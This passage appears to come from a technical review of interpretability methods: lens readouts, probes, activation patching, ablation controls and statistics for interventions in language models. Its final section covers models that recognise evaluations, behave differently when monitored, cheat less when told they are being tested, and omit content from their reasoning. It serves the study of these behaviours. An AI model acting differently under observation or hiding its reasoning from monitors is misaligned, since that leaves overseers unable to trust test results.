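The experimenters also built probes for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each probe into a part made from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little direct influence on the answer.

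Ablation gave similar results. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly reduced it on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Sonnet 4.5 also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

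In the most informative experiment for our purposes, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and one of several tasks, then replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked to name the language, the model said "French", and when asked for the currency used before the euro, it said "Franc" instead of "Peseta". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, "Spanish" or its equivalent appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks.

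The swaps that worked show that the edit was strong enough to change an answer. They don't fully explain why the others failed, because the edit didn't change the passage tokens and the model could still attend to them. The result shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on "Spanish" at the question tokens, but the same concept at the passage tokens might still matter.

### Replications and doubts

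Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that the lens finds something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, a shared store that many processes can read. Anthropic asked outside researchers to comment. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, takes no strong position on the analogy but is persuaded that models keep intermediate steps in some kind of "cognitive space" and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He also reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B.

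The review discusses another possible explanation for the swap results. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get "Paris" without reasoning in two steps. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at the same layers. In the Claude models, swapping "France" worked at earlier layers, which counts against this explanation, but on some of the Qwen prompts the two swaps were comparably effective. Nanda thinks the explanation is unlikely overall, though it may hold for some facts.

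Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. Errors in a lens direction matter more for editing than for reading, because ablating an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also increases the error.

In an independent test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the logit lens was better than the Jacobian lens at identifying the model's next word in all 11 layers tested in the small model and in 22 of 23 in the medium model. It was also better at identifying words up to five tokens ahead, which the Jacobian lens should be good at. Lack of data probably isn't the reason, because the test fitted the lens on 30 texts and then on 150, and Nanda reports that ten short prompts work well. The models may be too small to do much unspoken reasoning, and the logit lens is known to work unusually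 well on GPT-2. The test didn't look for intermediate steps like "spider", so it is stronger evidence against the Jacobian lens as a general readout than against the swap experiments.

### "Texas" in two places

If a concept is readable at two tokens, the model may use it at only one. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found this in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model, with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" is readable at "Dallas" and later at "is", the last token. The researchers swapped "Texas" for another state at each token, and did the same for countries in questions about cities elsewhere. As a comparison, they copied the whole activation from a prompt about a different city.

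| Measurement | City token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| State among the lens's top five words (U.S., median) | From layer 7 | From layer 23 |
| Swap gives the new capital, U.S. | 92% | At most 8% |
| Swap gives the new capital, world | 98% | At most 22% |
| Copying the whole activation changes the answer | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |

Random edits of the same size never redirected the answer. Swapping the city's name at the city token, "Dallas" for "Oakland", worked less well than swapping the state (65% for the U.S. questions and 85% for the others). This suggests that the model looks up the capital from the state it has already inferred.

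Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from "Texas" at the city token and not from the copy at the last token. The last row supports the first claim. The second is a little less certain, because the swap at the last token did change the model's answer to the Dallas question, though to "California" and not "Sacramento". Adding a word's direction this close to the output makes the model more likely to say that word, which could hide a smaller rise in "Sacramento". Comparing the logits of "Sacramento" and "Austin" directly would settle the second claim.

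In the world questions, swapping the country at the city token redirected almost every answer, so the model was usually using the country to find the capital. The lens was misleading here too. At the last token, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of the questions, which looks like a memorised link from city to capital.

In other tasks the swap failed because the direction was wrong. When the model had to give the opposite of a word or translate it into French, swapping the word along its lens direction succeeded at most 1% of the time, while copying the whole activation succeeded for 80% of the opposites and 88% of the translations. The model clearly represented the word and used it, but at layer 4 the lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own token. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower, which fits Ostrow and colleagues' account,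 since a word like "flat" has different effects in different contexts. An experimenter who had only the swap result might have concluded that the model didn't use the word it was translating.

### A large shift in the readout, a small one in the answer

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) compares how far a patch moves the readout with how far it moves the answer. Each prompt gives Qwen3.6-27B a table that pairs languages with symbols, then a passage, and asks which symbol matches the passage's language. In one prompt, the table pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V, and the passage is in Japanese, so the answer is K. If we patch in activations from a prompt with a Swedish passage and a different table, a model that uses the patched language should answer V. The donor prompt doesn't contain V, so the patch can't have copied that answer from it.

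Mazaheri patched three things at layer 39: the whole residual stream, the output of the attention layer, and the output of one attention head. All three improved the vocabulary rank of the donor's language in the lens by similar amounts, roughly 40- to 70-fold. Patching the residual stream produced the predicted answer in 29 of 80 pairs that hadn't given it before. Patching the attention output did so in 1, and patching the head in none.

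Counting changed answers exaggerates the contrast between the patches. The attention patch also raised the logit of the predicted symbol relative to the other wrong symbols, by about a seventh as much as the residual-stream patch. The three shifts in the lens readout were within 12% of one another, but the effects on this relative logit differed by a factor of 7.4, so a shift in the lens readout is a poor measure of influence on the answer.

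The lens direction still had some effect. When Mazaheri removed it from the patched residual stream, answers followed the donor 19% to 46% less often, depending on the layer and the pairing of prompts. Removing the same amount along a random direction had almost no effect. At least half of the influence must therefore come from something else in the stream.

A linear probe could also identify a passage's language when the task didn't require it. For example, when the question was whether the passage contained a question mark, the probe's accuracy was 0.575, compared with 0.05 for chance. Accuracy rose to 0.808 when the question asked for the language. So even a readout that varies with the task can be well above chance when the task doesn't require the concept.

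### Open and settled bets

People who have lost money tend to take more risks while the loss is only on paper, and fewer once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for a representation of whether an outcome is open or settled in Gemma 3 4B. They subtracted the average layer 18 activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones, using 756 matched pairs of prompts. The settled prompt scored higher along the resulting direction in 91.1% of the validation pairs and in 92.9% of 28 pairs that a different language model wrote. On prompts that asked for a wager or an investment choice, the figure was 80.6%.

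They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At every strength from −50 to +150, the median change in both was zero. The average wager rose slightly, by 7 to 15 francs, whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "open".

The pushes may simply have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue against this because a push in the opposite direction should at least have reversed the effect, but a push too weak to matter does nothing in either direction. On the prompts about wagers and investments, the open and settled versions were on average 137 apart along the direction. If that figure is in the same units as the steering, only the strongest push was large enough to cover that distance.

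A bigger worry is that the wager experiment steered only at the last token, at layer 18. In a model of the same family and size, Zahedi and colleagues found that replacing the entire activation at the last token before layer 25 had no effect on answers to their questions, even though the model was using the state at an earlier token all along. Wagers may work differently, but the steering could easily have missed a state that the model was using at an earlier token.

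It is also unclear how much Gemma's wagers depend on whether an outcome is open or settled. The behavioural results that show this sensitivity pool 25 models, and if Gemma's own wagers barely differ between matched prompts, there is little difference for any representation to explain. A supplementary test asked the model to label each situation as open or settled. Steering raised the share it labelled settled from 14.0% to 19.8% at +100 and lowered it to 12.0% at −100, but its labels were near chance even without steering. Walsh and Barkett accept that the null result applies only to this one layer and position. The result is good evidence that a direction can generalise as a readout and still be useless for steering in a particular setup, but weak evidence that the model ignores whether an outcome is open or settled.

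### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues tested which parts of a working probe matter. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements, and used a probe direction that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False score was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features, including a "shared" set that ranked fairly high on both lists and a set chosen by contribution to the probe's score, a measure that accounts for how active each feature is.

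| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain the fewer flips, since removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length and removing the shared features took away only 5.7%. Removing larger sets of shared features flipped up to 27% of answers.

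The paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, somewhat overstates these results. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the output. The first row also shows that we can use the probe to identify influential features if we take their activity into account. But we can't assume that the features most aligned with a probe are the ones the model uses.

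We also can't be sure that the influential features represent truth. In one run, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, but 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Removing a general tendency to say "True" would have a similar effect.

### Finding out why an edit did nothing

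We might exchange the "cannot eat nuts" coordinate between Anna's two prompts and find that y barely changes. The table lists the likely explanations and a way to check each.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or position | Copy the whole activation at each layer and token in turn | The answer changes elsewhere but not here |
| Wrong direction | Copy the whole activation at the same place | The whole activation works and the direction doesn't |
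| Dose too small | Increase the edit up to the natural gap between the prompts, then a little beyond | y moves steadily with the size of the edit |
| Later layers undo the edit | Read the concept again a few layers later | r has returned to its original value |
| Redundant copy | Edit every token and a band of layers at once | The answer changes only when all the copies change |
| Really unused | Make the same edit and ask a question that needs the concept | The other answer changes and this one doesn't |

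Copying whole activations is the best place to start because it shows where an edit could work before we choose a direction. An edit can work at only a few layers. In MicroLens, swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the opposite from "due" to "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18, the lens direction didn't match the word, and after layer 20, the information had already moved to later tokens. Patching one token may also be too little. When Mazaheri patched only the last token of the question, the share of answers that followed the donor rose by a negligible 2.5 percentage points, compared with 34 points for the last twelve tokens.

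A swap can be too weak without the experimenter noticing, because it exchanges only as much of the old concept as is already there. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts such as countries, months and numbers in 192 trials and got the expected answer in 76. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

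Mazaheri's experiments also show that an edit can fade in later layers. After a patch at layer 33, the lens no longer showed the donor's language in the later layers. About half the shift survived after a patch at layer 36, and nearly all of it survived after patches from layer 39 onward. Mazaheri suspects that the model recomputed the original language from the passage, which the patch had left intact. Blocking attention to the passage after the patch would test this. If the donor's language then survived, the null result from the layer 33 patch would not show whether the model uses the concept at that layer.

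If a model holds redundant copies of a concept, the edit has to cover every place where the concept is readable, as when Armstrong ablated the yes-or-no direction at all tokens. An equally broad edit along another direction can then rule out general damage to the model as the cause of a changed answer.

If the edit passes all these checks and y still doesn't change, the model probably doesn't use this representation for this question. For Anna, we could make the same edit and ask which foods she should avoid. If the model stops mentioning nuts but still predicts that she turned down the cake, the edit has changed what the model can report about her allergy without changing its prediction about the cake.

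Even when changing a representation doesn't change the output, the model may be using the same information in another form. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with a fixed line width, which requires keeping track of each line's length. Almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the lines broke. When they asked how many characters a line contained, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

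## Controls and statistics for interventions on the representation

When an edit changes the answer, we still need a comparison, because almost any edit to a network's activations changes something. Suppose removing the "cannot eat nuts" direction from Anna's "allergic" prompt lowers y from 2.0 to 0.8. To tell whether this fall of 1.2 is related to allergies, we have to know how far y falls when we remove something else. The table lists the usual comparisons from most lenient to strictest, with invented figures.

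| What we remove | Fall in y | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.1 | Any disturbance at this layer lowers y |
| The direction for an unrelated concept, such as "Anna is left-handed" | 0.5 | Removing any concept lowers y |
| Other directions or components that are equally active, or whose removal changes the activations equally | 0.9 on average, mostly 0.5 to 1.4 | Removing this much of anything lowers y |

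The fall of 1.2 is unremarkable compared with the last row, but an experimenter who used only the control in the first row would report an effect twelve times as large as the control's.

### Random directions

We make a random direction by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to the length of the tested direction. In a space with n coordinates, its cosine with any fixed direction is typically about 1/√n, so the two hardly overlap. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this cosine as 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a push along a language direction made 99.4% of the characters in a Qwen model's output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same length.

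Matching the lengths of the random and fitted vectors makes sense for steering, but it doesn't make two ablations equal in size. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction, and that component is usually small for a random direction. If the activation has length 100 and 2,500 coordinates, the component along a random direction is typically about 100/√2,500 = 2, while the component along a fitted direction might be 30.

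Researchers can check whether a control intervention affected the model's output at all. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a random direction from all 80 layers of a model, in two complementary halves of the data. This changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half and 44 of 50 in the other. The behaviour of interest, which the paper calls derailing, barely changed, going from 21 responses to 19 in the first half and staying at 23 in the second. Removing the fitted direction reduced it to 9 and 5. A change of wording is a fairly weak check, since one different token early on can alter everything after it, but it does show that the control had some effect.

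How a push is scaled can also reverse a conclusion. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) steered three chat models along directions related to empathy, including "Recognition", which concerns understanding what the other person is going through. Jisun first scaled each push by how much the activations normally vary along its direction. Random pushes then barely changed the text. Steered and unsteered responses had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.83 for Recognition. But the random pushes were also shorter. When Jisun made them the same length as the Recognition pushes, they changed the text about as much, so the rewriting came from the length of the push and not from empathy.

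A random push of the same size as the intervention is a lenient control, because networks are insensitive to most directions. Outperforming it shows that the direction matters, but does not necessarily show that the concept does. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered prompts on which a model had failed and pushed the activations halfway towards those of the unaltered prompts. This corrected 51.4% of the failures, compared with 2.8% for random pushes of equal length. Each push was specific to its own prompt, so the effect need not involve any single concept.

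### Directions for other concepts

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used several controls on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. Their prompts slip in a falsehood, for example by asking how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. In 25 cases the model went along with the falsehood although the Jacobian lens showed the true name in its activations. They removed one lens direction at a time:

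| Direction removed | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The false name | 22 | 11 |
| A random direction | 7 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| The true name | 12 | 0 |

The unrelated word changed fewer answers than the random direction, so by that measure it was the weaker control. If a concept isn't active in a prompt, there is little to remove, so a control with a meaningful label doesn't guarantee a strict comparison.

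Davide and Collovà use the last row to argue that removing the false name doesn't work merely by disturbing the model more. I don't find this convincing, because removing the true name changed about half as many answers and also makes the true name harder for the model to output. In their test on 116 prompts that the model had answered truthfully, the same edit removed the truth from 99 answers, and a random direction removed it from 3. This is a good check that the ablation removes what it should, but it means the true-name control could hardly have produced a correction. A fairer control would remove a third name that is active in the same prompts, such as another city.

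### Components matched on activity

Methods that search for important components tend to pick active ones, and removing active components does more damage. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic, it interrupted itself and gave a better answer in 3.8% of responses. Setting 26 sparse autoencoder features to zero lowered this to 2.8%. Doing the same to three random sets of 26 features that fired about as often and as strongly gave 4.2%, which is evidence that general damage didn't cause the drop.

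McKenzie and colleagues had found the 26 features using the same 38 prompts, so they repeated the test on 20 new prompts. The rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but each condition had only about 240 responses. A drop from 12 responses to 9 is far too small to confirm the effect.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used matched controls on a larger scale. They studied models that classify a person describing a picture as cognitively healthy or impaired, based on speech, a transcript or both. For each model and type of input, they selected two sets of neurons, or "masks", each containing 0.5% of the MLP neurons. Neurons in one mask fire more often for people the model classifies as healthy, and those in the other fire more often for people it classifies as impaired. Setting the neurons in a mask to zero should shift the model's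 classification away from that mask's class.

Seven of 24 masks passed a comparison with 20 random sets of neurons that matched the mask's number of neurons in each layer. For the eight masks with the largest effects, the researchers then drew 20 sets that also matched the mask's firing frequency and average activation. Six of the eight passed this second comparison. The table shows four of the eight. Positive numbers are shifts in log-odds towards "impaired".

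| Mask | Input | Shift from mask | Matched sets, mean ± SD | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, healthy | Both | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o, impaired | Both | −2.63 | −0.64 ± 0.86 | Yes |
| Kimi-Audio, healthy | Speech | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 | No |
| Qwen3-Omni, impaired | Both | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 | No |

In the last row, most of the matched sets produced larger shifts than the mask, but in the opposite direction. The mask therefore looks weaker than arbitrary active neurons if we compare only sizes, but with the signs kept it lies 2.43 below the average control, the largest gap of all eight. Perhaps zeroing active neurons in this model tends to push it towards "impaired", and this mask's specific effect outweighs that. Zhao and colleagues are cautious and don't count the result as a pass. Experimenters should decide before running the controls whether the test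 concerns sizes or signed effects.

The matched sets also retain some of the difference between the two classes, so this comparison may subtract part of the real effect. A control clause can do the same when it overlaps with the critical clause.

### A control matched on the wrong quantity

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied why models favour particular numbers when any number would do. Asked for a number between 1 and 40, Qwen3-4B chose 17 in 2% of its replies. With one MLP neuron set to zero, it chose 17 in 77%. As a control, they zeroed 100 random neurons, and the largest increase in the probability of 17 was 0.003.

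The control neurons had output weights of about the same length as the tested neuron's, but zeroing them could still make a much smaller change to the residual stream. A neuron adds z·v to the residual stream, where v is its fixed vector of output weights and z is its activation on the current prompt. Zeroing the neuron removes z·v, so the size of the change is |z| times the length of v. On one prompt in the study, the tested neuron had a z of about −9.9. Zeroing a control neuron with the same length of v but a z of 0.1 would make a change about 1% as large.

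Huang and Liu point out this mismatch, and in a later experiment they used a control neuron whose edit changed the residual stream by the same amount. They added or subtracted fixed doses and measured the model's preference for 17 over 23. On six prompts not used to select the neuron, the tested neuron moved the log-odds by 0.533 on average, and the control moved them by 0.065. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the effect, though one control isn't enough to tell how much such neurons vary. Across all 18 prompts, the control also moved the preference in the predicted direction at 20 of 36 doses and clearly in the opposite direction at only 2, so predicting the direction correctly was weak evidence by itself.

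A similar problem arose with an attention head. The control head's output changed only 4.4% as much as the tested head's, and it moved the answer score by at most 0.00008, compared with 0.153 for the tested head. Scaling the control's change up to match the tested head's would give an effect of about 0.002, which is still tiny, but this assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change.

*DV-Lens* (2026) edits a model's weights. For its controls, it chooses weights similar in size to the ones it edits and rescales a random edit to the size of the real one. The real edits succeeded 30.8% of the time and the controls 3.1%.

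### Five attention heads in GPT-2

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an ordinary ablation experiment on GPT-2 small. In the experiment, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth.

The original code didn't ablate the intended head. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes every head into every output. To remove the third head, the code should zero numbers 129 to 192 before the multiplication. It zeroed those positions after the multiplication, which removed part of the combined output of all 12 heads. The effects from the wrong and corrected versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. A short test catches this error by checking that the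 edit changes only the intended numbers.

Accuracy was also a poor measure. GPT-2 scored 99.5% on copying and 0% on the control task, adding two numbers. A score of 0% can't fall, so a head whose removal damaged both tasks equally could seem specific to copying. Accuracy near 100% can also fail to show damage to copying. The log-probability of the correct word averaged −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the most important heads lowered the log-probability by about 0.41, to a probability of about 29%, which can easily still make the word the model's first choice. Huang therefore used log-probability for both tasks.

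Huang ranked all 144 heads on 100 sequences, then measured the top five on 100 other sequences, where their average effect was 0.412. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose effects averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the top five, whose effects averaged 0.051. None of these sets reached 0.412.

This test is fairly easy to pass. The rankings from the two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974, so the top five heads from one half were almost certain to do well in the other, and random sets would rarely match them. The result shows that the heads' effects are repeatable. To find out whether the heads are specific to copying, Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic, which left a difference of only 0.139. About 8% of random sets did at least as well (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun the difference shrank to 0.056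 (p = 0.274). The smaller DistilGPT2 passed this second test (p = 0.001). For GPT-2, the evidence supports the claim that these heads matter for copying, but they may matter about as much for other tasks.

### Side effects that look specific

An edit can lower a score more than random controls do partly because it shortens the answers. Jisun removed the Recognition direction from every layer of Gemma-2-9B while it answered 50 prompts. GPT-4o then rated how well each answer showed understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 0.40 points lower than after removing random directions, but the answers were also shorter, at 66 words instead of 100. GPT-4o gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word, so the 34 missing words explain about 34 × 0.0067 = 0.23 points of the drop. After Jisun adjusted for length and compared answers within each prompt, the remaining change was −0.13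 points, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to +0.08.

A separate classifier, which scores empathy from 0 to 2 and reads only the first 64 tokens, gave a different result. Its score fell by 0.199 before the same adjustment for length and by 0.193 after it, with an interval from −0.35 to −0.03. This is reasonable evidence that something besides length changed. However, nearly every ablated answer was shorter, so there were few comparisons at equal length, and a check using prompt averages gave p = 0.06. Adjusting for length may also remove part of the effect being measured, since a model that represents someone's situation better may have more to say about it.

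Scoring a single answer token, as with y, avoids the length problem, but a general bias towards one answer can still affect the score. For the four audio-model masks with the strongest results, adding one constant to every recording's score reproduced 61% to 91% of the change, and the order of the recordings stayed much the same. The masked neurons mainly shift the model's threshold for answering "impaired" and have much less effect on how well it tells the two groups apart. Masking them didn't change its judgements of speakers' gender, so the bias is at least specific to this question.

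A null result also requires checking that the measure can detect a difference. Steering along Recognition had no measurable effect on the classifier's score for understanding, but the classifier also failed to distinguish the answers within 16 pairs written to differ in understanding. Jisun therefore calls the effect unmeasurable rather than absent.

### The smallest p-value from 20 draws

Suppose the tested direction has a larger effect than all of 20 control directions. If it were no different from the controls, each of the 21 would be equally likely to come first, so the probability of this result is 1/21, or about 0.048. In general:

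p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of control draws and k is the number of those draws whose effect is at least as large as the tested one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula because adding 1 keeps the false-positive rate at or below the stated level. The smallest possible p-value is 1/4 with three draws, 1/13 (0.077) with the 12 random directions in one of Jisun's tests, and 1/1,001 with Huang's 1,000 draws.

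Twenty draws are just enough for one test at the 0.05 level, but not for many. Zhao and colleagues corrected for their 24 masks with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and accepts the i smallest if the i-th is at most 0.05 × i/24. With a minimum of 0.048, no mask could pass unless at least 23 of the 24 beat all their controls. They therefore assumed that the control effects follow a normal distribution and calculated:

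t = (effect of mask − mean of controls) / [SD of controls × √(1 + 1/20)]

For Qwen3-Omni's "healthy" mask, this gives (1.77 + 0.16) / (0.76 × 1.025) = 2.48, or p ≈ 0.02 for this measure. The extra precision depends on the shape of the distribution's tails, which 20 draws can barely check, so it is better to run more controls when compute allows. Counting the masks that beat all 20 of their random sets provides a check that doesn't need the assumption. About one would be expected by chance, and there were nine.

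### Prompts, speakers and control sets

The sample size for comparing a mask with its controls should be the number of sets of neurons, because the test is meant to show whether one set stands out among many. Treating each recording as a separate observation of the difference can give a smaller p-value, but random masks then come out as significant too. Zhao and colleagues tried this using only random masks, testing each against the others, and 75% to 95% of them were significant. Any two sets of neurons differ slightly in their effects, and enough recordings will reveal the difference.

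Huang and Liu measured the rise from 2% to 77% using 16 prompt wordings, with 32 replies to each. Treating these as 512 independent replies would give a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points. But replies to the same wording resemble one another, so Huang and Liu used a bootstrap over wordings. They drew 16 wordings at random with replacement, kept all the replies to each, recalculated the increase, and repeated this many times. The resulting interval was 56 to 92 points, more than four times as wide. If one speaker provides several recordings, the bootstrap should resample speakers instead of individual recordings.

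### Searching through layers

If a direction has no effect and we test it at 30 layers, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%, assuming the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, direction and strength on one set of templates and test only that choice on another. Effects chosen for their size usually shrink when measured again. In Jisun's study, only one of nine ablations produced a drop that stood out. That drop was 0.53 on the first 15 prompts and later shrank to 0.40.

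When there is too little data to split, we can run the same search on the controls. We test each random direction at all 30 layers, keep its largest effect, and compare the tested direction's largest effect with these. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) shows how much this can change the significance threshold, in predictions from repeated measurements of the same people. It shuffled the labels to find what scores arise by chance. Repeating model selection on each shuffled dataset raised the score that only 5% of these datasets exceeded from 0.676 to 0.715.

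A fitted direction has a similar advantage over a random one, because the fitting procedure has already searched for a direction that matches the labels. A fairer control is to shuffle the labels, fit a new probe and ablate the direction it finds. This assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if there were no real relationship, a condition that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls exchangeability. Shuffling labels freely across minimal pairs violates this condition, because each pair has exactly one prompt of each kind and pairs from the same template are alike. We should instead swap labels only within pairs, and swap all the pairs from one template together. With five templates there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to do this, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, however many prompts each template produces.

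## Applying the tests to models that recognise an evaluation

Safety tests are evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves in much the same way when nobody is testing it. A model might become more careful because it represents "I am being tested", or the wording of the test might make it more careful by some other route while the representation has no effect. The first case is the chain again, and the second is the fork. A tool that reads the representation can help us detect unreliable test results if the representation drives the behaviour, but otherwise it may raise false alarms or miss the problem.

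The question is urgent because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

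Counting how often a model mentions being tested can mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an earlier AISI comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When AISI asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 brought this up unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

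### Telling the model that it is being tested

The link from text to behaviour is the easiest to test because it needs no access to activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and the chart covers one environment and one added sentence.

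That sentence tells the model both that it is being tested and what the test measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested these separately. Telling agents that they were being evaluated produced no significant change, but telling them the evaluation's objective substantially improved or worsened their performance, depending on whether the stated objective was correct. Their models and tasks were different, but Fable 5.2 may have been responding mainly to the words "measures agent behaviour". Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they tested did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so we can't assume that recognising a test makes a model look safer.

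*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 models the same harmful requests under different framings and used another model to judge whether they had complied.

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |

Mentioning a grader lowers compliance by 4.8 percentage points compared with the original request but raises it by 1.0 point compared with the "real situation" framing, so the choice of control clause reverses the sign of the effect. Two other framings changed average compliance by only 0.1 points, so extra text alone isn't enough to lower it. Perhaps both of the effective framings make the request seem more consequential, in which case the drop needn't depend on the model representing "I am being tested".

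### Probe scores and what the model says

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looks for the representation in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It uses 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in their evaluation-related wording, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The direction at each layer is the average difference between the paired prompts' last-token activations.

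They tested this direction by using it to separate prompts in an honesty benchmark, MASK, from real user conversations. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random benchmark prompt above a random conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. It exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The 16 pairs are well matched, but the benchmark prompts and conversations also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that the matched pairs make it unlikely that the direction relies on such differences. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. In one model, averaging the probe's score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, which is worse than guessing and suggests that something other than evaluation affects the score.

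Next, they generated three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. A judge model rated how clearly the reasoning showed awareness of being tested, from 0 (none) to 3 (changing the answer because of it). In every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe score and this rating did not exceed 0.19 in absolute value at any layer.

This looks much weaker than an AUROC of 0.7, but the two numbers are on different scales. If a share p of responses gets a rating above 0, and we treat all those ratings as equal, then:

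rank correlation = (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12p(1 − p))

For Qwen3-32B, p is 0.053, so even a perfect probe would have a correlation of only 0.39. The highest observed correlation, 0.188, is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.74 for picking out the responses that mention a test. For Nemotron3-49B, p is 0.0017, so no probe could have a correlation above 0.07.

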